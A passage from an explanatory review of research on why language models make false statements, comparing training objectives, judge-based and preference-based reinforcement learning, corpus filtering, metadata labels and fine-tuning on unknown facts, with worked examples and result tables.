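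Showing the judge the original text improved its grading of model-written continuations, but the grades still depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-OSS-120B found definite errors in 93% of a model's continuations under the strictest wording and 43% under the most lenient. Its agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 57% to 95% of the continuations, depending on the wording, and averaged 73%. Tan and colleagues treated GPT-4o as the standard because its grades looked best when they inspected them by hand, but they don't report either model's error rate against human labels.

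Strong models can also be poor judges of two competing texts. In another test, Tan and colleagues had one model insert factual errors or unsafe content into passages, then asked other models to pick the original. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored close to chance, choosing correctly 45% to 56% of the time depending on the source of the text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 66% to 85%. The models tended to favour text that felt complete. Further training raised the smaller model's score above 90%.

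The judge may also preserve popular errors. Its instructions are to assume that the human continuation is accurate, though it may also use general knowledge. On the forum question about knuckles, 70% of the original replies say "harmful". If the judge marks any contradiction of the original as an error, "harmful" earns 0.7 points on average and "harmless" earns 0.3. Preference training moves the model towards the higher-scoring answer instead of matching how often each answer appears, so the myth would end up in more than 70% of the model's replies. If the judge relies on its medical knowledge over the original text, the myth could become rarer.

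### Did the model learn any facts?

The judge only chooses among continuations that the model has written. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 800 cities for Edith Marlow's birthplace, the chance that any of 16 continuations names Leeds is about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the best of the 16 probably doesn't name a city. If the model already gives Leeds a probability of 20%, the chance rises to 97%, and the judge can usually reward the right answer. The method should therefore strengthen facts that the model partly knows and discourage specific claims about facts it doesn't know.

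The preferences also carry little information. There are 240 ways to choose a best and a worst continuation from 16, so each choice conveys at most 7.9 bits. At an average loss of 1.8 nats per token, the original 128 tokens contain about 330 bits, although most of those concern wording. A few bits about which claims are safe to make may be very useful, but teaching a model facts such as birthplaces this way would be slow.

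The MMLU scores fit this account. The model scored 27.9% after training with the judge and 26.7% after ordinary further pretraining. Both scores are so close to chance that the test might miss small gains in knowledge, but there is no sign of a large one. The evidence suggests that the model mostly became better at choosing what to write.

This improvement takes much more computation than ordinary pretraining, which needs only one pass over the original 128 tokens. For each passage, the model writes up to 2,048 tokens, and the much larger judge grades 16 continuations and makes 120 comparisons between pairs. Tan and colleagues tried to save time by comparing each continuation only with the original text. With eight continuations, the factuality average fell only from 56.9 to 55.7, but the model won 64.2% of quality comparisons against the original model, down from 83.1%. They accept that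 the method is slow, but argue that it will become more attractive as computing power grows and developers run out of new text.

### Training against a model's favourite errors

Liu and colleagues supply the right answers directly. Their method, PretrainRL, teaches the model these answers while making common wrong ones less likely.

To find wrong answers, they ask a base model factual questions and use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each token instead of only one. They discard the right answers and collect the 20 most frequent wrong ones for each type of question, such as who composed a piece of music. They then pair each right answer with five wrong ones drawn at random from that pool.

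The preference loss for a right answer y and a wrong answer z is

−ln σ(β [ln(q(y)/q₀(y)) − ln(q(z)/q₀(z))])

where q₀ is the model before this training, q is the model now, β is a constant (0.1 in their experiments) and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so the loss can fall even when the right answer becomes less probable. Suppose that the right answer drops from 1% to 0.5% and the wrong one from 10% to 0.1%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, although the model is now less likely to give the right answer. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary log loss on the right answers.

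The table adds results for the preference loss to the earlier PopQA results for ordinary training. It gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Base model | Before | Preference loss only | Ordinary loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05 | 9.67 | 29.97 | 37.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32 | 13.08 | 38.53 | 48.61 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.66 | 15.68 | 13.40 | 50.16 |

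Training on the preference loss alone made every model worse. For Qwen3-4B, the share of questions with the right answer among the model's top 50 candidates fell from 31.6% to 18.1%. But when the right answer did appear, the model gave it a higher probability than before. It had concentrated on fewer answers, much as a model can under the reverse KL.

The models had almost certainly seen the tested facts in training. Liu and colleagues trained on PopQA's roughly 13,000 questions, repeating them three times, and describe no separate test set. The comparison between methods is still fair, since every method used the same questions and answers. But the scores measure how well a model memorised those answers, and don't show that it would make fewer errors about anything else. Even after training with both losses, Qwen3-4B got 62% of the questions wrong.

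Adding the preference loss seems to have improved both how often Qwen3-4B had the right answer among its 50 leading candidates and how often it chose that answer when it was there. With the ordinary loss alone, the right answer was among the candidates for 60.4% of the questions, and the model's accuracy was about half that figure. With both losses, the right answer was among the candidates for 66.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 57% of that figure.

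For a question outside the list, lowering the probability of a popular wrong answer doesn't teach the model the right one. The probability may go to another wrong answer, as when an unlikelihood penalty moved it from Hull to York. Liu and colleagues suggest that base models often have the right answer stored. When they asked what Yungay is the capital of, "Yungay Province" ranked 29th among Qwen's candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They call this latent memory, but the answer repeats a name from the question, so Qwen could have produced it without having learned anything about Yungay.

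Liu and colleagues report no noticeable overall decline in other abilities after this training, and Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU barely changed. But its score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 on school mathematics problems. These losses are small compared with the near-total collapse after ordinary fine-tuning, but they came from training on only 13,000 facts.

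### Rewards for predicting the real text

Other researchers also use reinforcement learning in pretraining but take the reward from the corpus. In the method of Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token. The reward is

ln q(actual token | text and reasoning) − ln q̄(actual token | text)

where q̄ comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of "Leeds" from 0.02 to 0.10, the reward is ln 5, or 1.61. On average, the reward equals the reduction in log loss that the reasoning brings about.

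The method therefore keeps the original training target. Suppose the averaged copy gives "harmful" a probability of 70% on the knuckle question. If the model recalls the medical evidence in its reasoning and raises the probability of "harmless" to 90%, its average reward is −1.03, because most writers put "harmful". Training would discourage that reasoning even though it leads to the right answer.

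Reasoning can still help with facts that follow from other facts, and it clearly helped with test problems. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on maths and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary further pretraining raised it to only 30.9. In another comparison, with equal computation, a model trained with the method on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4, and one trained the ordinary way on 6 billion tokens averaged 38.0.

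*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, in which the model reasons and then predicts a whole sentence. A second model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as what comes next in the real text, and 0 otherwise, without checking whether either is true.

Neither paper's main results include a test of hallucination. The closest evidence is MMLU, which depends partly on factual knowledge. Hatamizadeh and colleagues raised a 12-billion-parameter model's score from 54.1% to 78.8% with only 250 million further tokens, far too little text to teach it that much academic knowledge. The model had probably become better at using what it knew, or at giving answers in the expected form. Li and colleagues' results give a reason to suspect that it was the form of the answers. Before applying their method to Qwen3-4B, they fine-tuned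 it to follow instructions, and this alone raised its MMLU score from 30.6% to 77.8%. Their method then added 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and none for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

The reward for matching whole sentences could even make some false statements more common. Its average is the probability that the model's sentence matches the writer's, so it works like the linear score. On the knuckle question, a model gets the most reward by always saying "harmful". For an unknown birthday, guessing gets more reward than saying "I don't know", which rarely matches the text.

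## Is the objective or the data at fault?

Researchers who want a model to make fewer false statements can change the loss or the training text. The better choice depends on where the errors come from, which researchers can partly work out with simple arithmetic.

### Errors in the data and errors of fit

Let E be the set of false texts. Then p(E) is the share of the data that is false, q(E) is the share of the model's output that is false, and

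q(E) ≤ p(E) + TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation distance. This distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of texts, so the gap between q(E) and p(E) can't exceed it.

Suppose 90% of writers correctly say that Edith Marlow was born in Leeds and 10% say Hull. A model gives Leeds a probability of 60%, Hull 25% and York 15%. It answers falsely 40% of the time. Of those 40 percentage points, 10 match the errors in the data and 30 come from the model's poor fit. The table compares this with the knuckle question and her birthday. In the last column, the program gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise says "I don't know".

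| Question | False in the data | Distance between data and model | False when the model samples | False with the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is cracking your knuckles harmful? | 70% | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Where was Edith Marlow born? | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| When is her birthday? | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0% |

The 50% rule greatly changes the number of false answers without changing the data or the model. Giving a single sample as the answer is therefore another possible cause of falsehood, which the inequality leaves out. The rule also makes the knuckle answers worse, because the model assigns the myth a fairly high probability.

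Log loss is lowest when the second term, the distance, is zero, so a model with a distance of 30% has fallen short of the objective. It may have too few parameters, or it may have been trained on too few pages about Edith Marlow, which is a shortage of data. The objective is responsible only for how it spreads a misfit that the model can't avoid, as it did with Anna and Ben.

The inequality also gives only an upper limit. A model that always answered "harmless" would have a distance of 70% from the data but would never say anything false.

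### How researchers divide the blame

Kalai and colleagues mainly blame fitting a model to text, since their lower bound on errors holds even when the text is error-free. They also list false training text as a cause, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and think it too obvious to need a formal treatment.

Kalai and colleagues also describe some causes of error that involve neither false text nor missing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, the data can't explain the difference. They suggest that V3 was the poorer model for the task, partly because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters.

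Liu and colleagues blame both the corpus and the training method. In their paper's abstract, they attribute factual hallucination to an imbalanced corpus, but in the introduction they write that the deeper reason lies "not in noisy or polluted data, but in the pretraining paradigm itself".

These claims are compatible, because a corpus can be imbalanced without containing any errors. Every sentence in their shoe example is true, and the problem arises only because Brand B appears so rarely. If the brands were equally common, ignoring the brand would add nearly 90 times as much to the average loss on the colour, so the same loss would push even a small model much harder to learn the difference. Liu and colleagues nevertheless advise against rebalancing the corpus, which they say can introduce new biases.

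Tan and colleagues accept that a model can hallucinate no matter how factual its training text is. They also object to removing all false and unsafe text, because a model that has never seen such text can't learn to steer away from it, and users will sometimes include it in their prompts.

### Filtering and rewriting the corpus

A filter would have to be very thorough to remove a popular myth. If it deleted half of the forum replies that call knuckle-cracking harmful, 54% of the remaining replies would make the same claim. To get that share below 10%, it would have to delete more than 95% of the original replies that make the claim. And if the filter mistakenly deleted the only page about Edith Marlow, the model would have to guess her birthplace.

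Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give some evidence on ordinary quality filtering. They trained four 1.6-billion-parameter models on web text, all with log loss. For one model, a classifier picked the best 70% of documents from a larger pool. For another, they labelled each document with its source.

| Training text | Perplexity | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
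|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens | 13.2 | 35.2 | 36.1 | 55.7 |
| The same amount, filtered | 13.3 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.0 |
| 240 billion tokens | 12.9 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 56.7 |
| 160 billion tokens, sources labelled | 13.3 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 56.7 |

Filtering raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.6 points, but so did training on another 80 billion tokens of the original text. The classifier rates the quality of text without checking facts. It had already selected the original text from a larger collection, so a second pass may have had little left to remove. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so chance alone could move a score by a point or two, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

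Rewriting a document can help when it leaves out something the model needs, as Lee and colleagues found when they added article titles to Wikipedia sentences. Tan and colleagues had a strong model replace the ends of bad passages with better ones, but they trained that rewriter only for their safety experiments.

### Labelling the text

Gao and colleagues labeled each document by placing its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. They give the example of text about Tim Cook, the head of Apple, which ranges from biographies to a joke that he doesn't cook anymore. The model reads the label as context, and the loss covers only the document's own tokens. They left the labels out for the last 10% of training because a model trained with labels throughout did much worse without them.

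A label lets the model learn a separate error rate for each source, even though it doesn't remove any falsehoods. A medical site's label could therefore make the knuckle myth rarer, as the careful expert's label did for the perfect predictor.

Gao and colleagues tested whether labels can steer a model by putting different website domains before test questions, with no solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% with a trivia site's label, and 53.6% with the label of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. On school science questions from OpenBookQA, it scored 52.4% with the trivia label and 47.8% with the 4chan label. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so the label must have changed how the model used it.

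The names of the sites hardly mattered for the general gain, since the average over the ten tests stayed at 56.7 when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string. They conclude that labels help mainly by showing which documents belong together. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' idea that a model learns truthfulness from clusters of similar authors, although none of these tests isolates popular myths.

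Labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels made them worse at inferring from a short prompt what kind of text they were reading. With longer prompts, they did as well as models trained without labels. The short-prompt result may matter for chatbots, because users often ask short questions and give no source.

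A label can describe a text's quality instead of its origin. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text for offensiveness, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the marked text, then began each generation with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on unmarked text. Marking the text from the start also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on marked text.

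Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods first among the faults that models copy from the internet, but they tested only offensive language, personal data and the style of computer code. A classifier can usually detect an insult from its wording, but the wording of "Edith Marlow was born in Hull" doesn't show whether it is true. Labeling sentences as true or false would therefore require a judge with access to the facts.

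### Is some bad text useful?

Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should keep unwanted text in the corpus and mark it, because removing it leaves models less to learn from and can make them less robust. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports this for toxic text. As the share of toxic text in pretraining rose, models produced more toxic output before post-training, but they also became better at recognising toxicity and represented it more distinctly. Post-training could then remove the toxic output more easily. Too much toxic text could reverse this advantage.

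The paper leaves open whether this holds for other traits. Ravfogel and colleagues' calculation suggests that it might hold for truth, because in their artificial data a signal for truth lowers the loss only if some sequences are false. A model trained only on true statements might therefore never learn to tell true from false, which would matter mainly when a user's prompt contained a falsehood.

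### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning experiments can control for which facts a model has already learned, which is hard in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on questions about facts from Wikidata. They asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples, and each time took the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. For instance, the model placed Benedict, a town in Hubbard County, in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

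They then fine-tuned the model on different sets of questions with correct answers. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, at the best stopping point (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
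|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes through facts it didn't know, the model wrongly answered 44% of questions about facts it had previously recalled every time, even though every answer in the training set was true. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early prevented most of it. Training on where places are could also harm answers to other kinds of question, such as who founded a company.

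Whether a fact is unknown depends on the model. Training on "Edith Marlow was born in Leeds" could be harmless for a model that has already learned the fact and harmful for one that hasn't, even with the same loss function. The fault would then lie in the combination of loss function, data and model.

Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table gives results per hundred test questions after 50 passes, calculated from the published accuracy and answer rate.

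| Answers to unknown questions in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds, although the loss was the same and the new labels contained less information about the world.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that whenever a model meets an unfamiliar question, it falls back on a blind guess learned from earlier unfamiliar questions. When the model can't connect those earlier questions with their answers, it can still lower the loss by learning which answers they tend to have. With log loss, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those questions.

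"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" tested whether a model's answers to unfamiliar questions follow the answers its fine-tuning data gave to such questions. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions with the options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached the same even split. On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity. Its rate of abstention didn't depend on how familiar a question was.

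The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored zero.

### Bad habits or overwritten facts?

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the idea this way: training on new facts teaches the model to produce statements that its own knowledge doesn't support. For example, a person who knows that Edith Marlow was born in Leeds might write "Leeds" as the sample answer to a question about her birthplace. If the model doesn't know where she was born, it can learn from the example to name a town anyway. By the same reasoning, a writer who answers "I don't know" to a question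 the model can answer would teach it to withhold facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, challenge this as an explanation of why models forget facts they knew. They first reproduced the effect on newer models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and its accuracy on other known facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. They then found several ways to prevent most of this:

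- Training only on the known facts left accuracy at 95.8%.
- Adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the model's own earlier predictions cut the fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.
- Updating only the attention layers left accuracy at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

The first remedy changes the data, the second changes the loss, and the third changes which parts of the model can learn. Each works without the other two, so none of these experiments can identify a single cause of the damage.

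To find out how the damage happens, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and the countries they were in. Some places had names made from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak when the names looked real, but by no more than 4 when they were codes. Both sets should have done similar harm if the model had simply picked up a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the network represents similarly. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the model forgot more when the invented names were closer to real ones in the network's representations.

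This is good evidence about facts a model used to know. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument as a whole, because Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues studied questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, and found that the training answers determined whether it guessed. A model could easily have both problems, losing facts it once knew and guessing at ones it never did.

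### What would count against each culprit?

Popular myths are the strongest evidence against the data. When 70% of writers write "harmful", training a model to match their text can't make "harmless" its usual answer. But false text can't be the whole explanation, because Miao and Kearns's word-pair models produced false records after training on records that all counted as true. Someone who blames the data could reply that the models hardly ever did this when the records repeated, so the corpus was still at fault for mentioning each fact too rarely.

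For obscure facts, the case against the objective is stronger. A guess at Edith Marlow's birthday has a lower loss than "I don't know" even if every training text is true. Gekhman and colleagues provide evidence against this view. With the same loss but relabelled data, they largely succeeded in training a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. But they first had to find out what the model didn't know. The writers of a pretraining corpus can't know which facts a future model will fail to learn, so they can't put "I don't know" in the right places.

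The decision to assert a guess seems most at fault when a model's samples disagree. Cohen and colleagues removed most of the wrong answers on PopQA, along with many correct ones, by withholding any answer that fewer than half the samples supported. False answers that pass this test count against this explanation. A model that has learned how often people repeat the knuckle myth gives it in most of its samples, so the myth passes.
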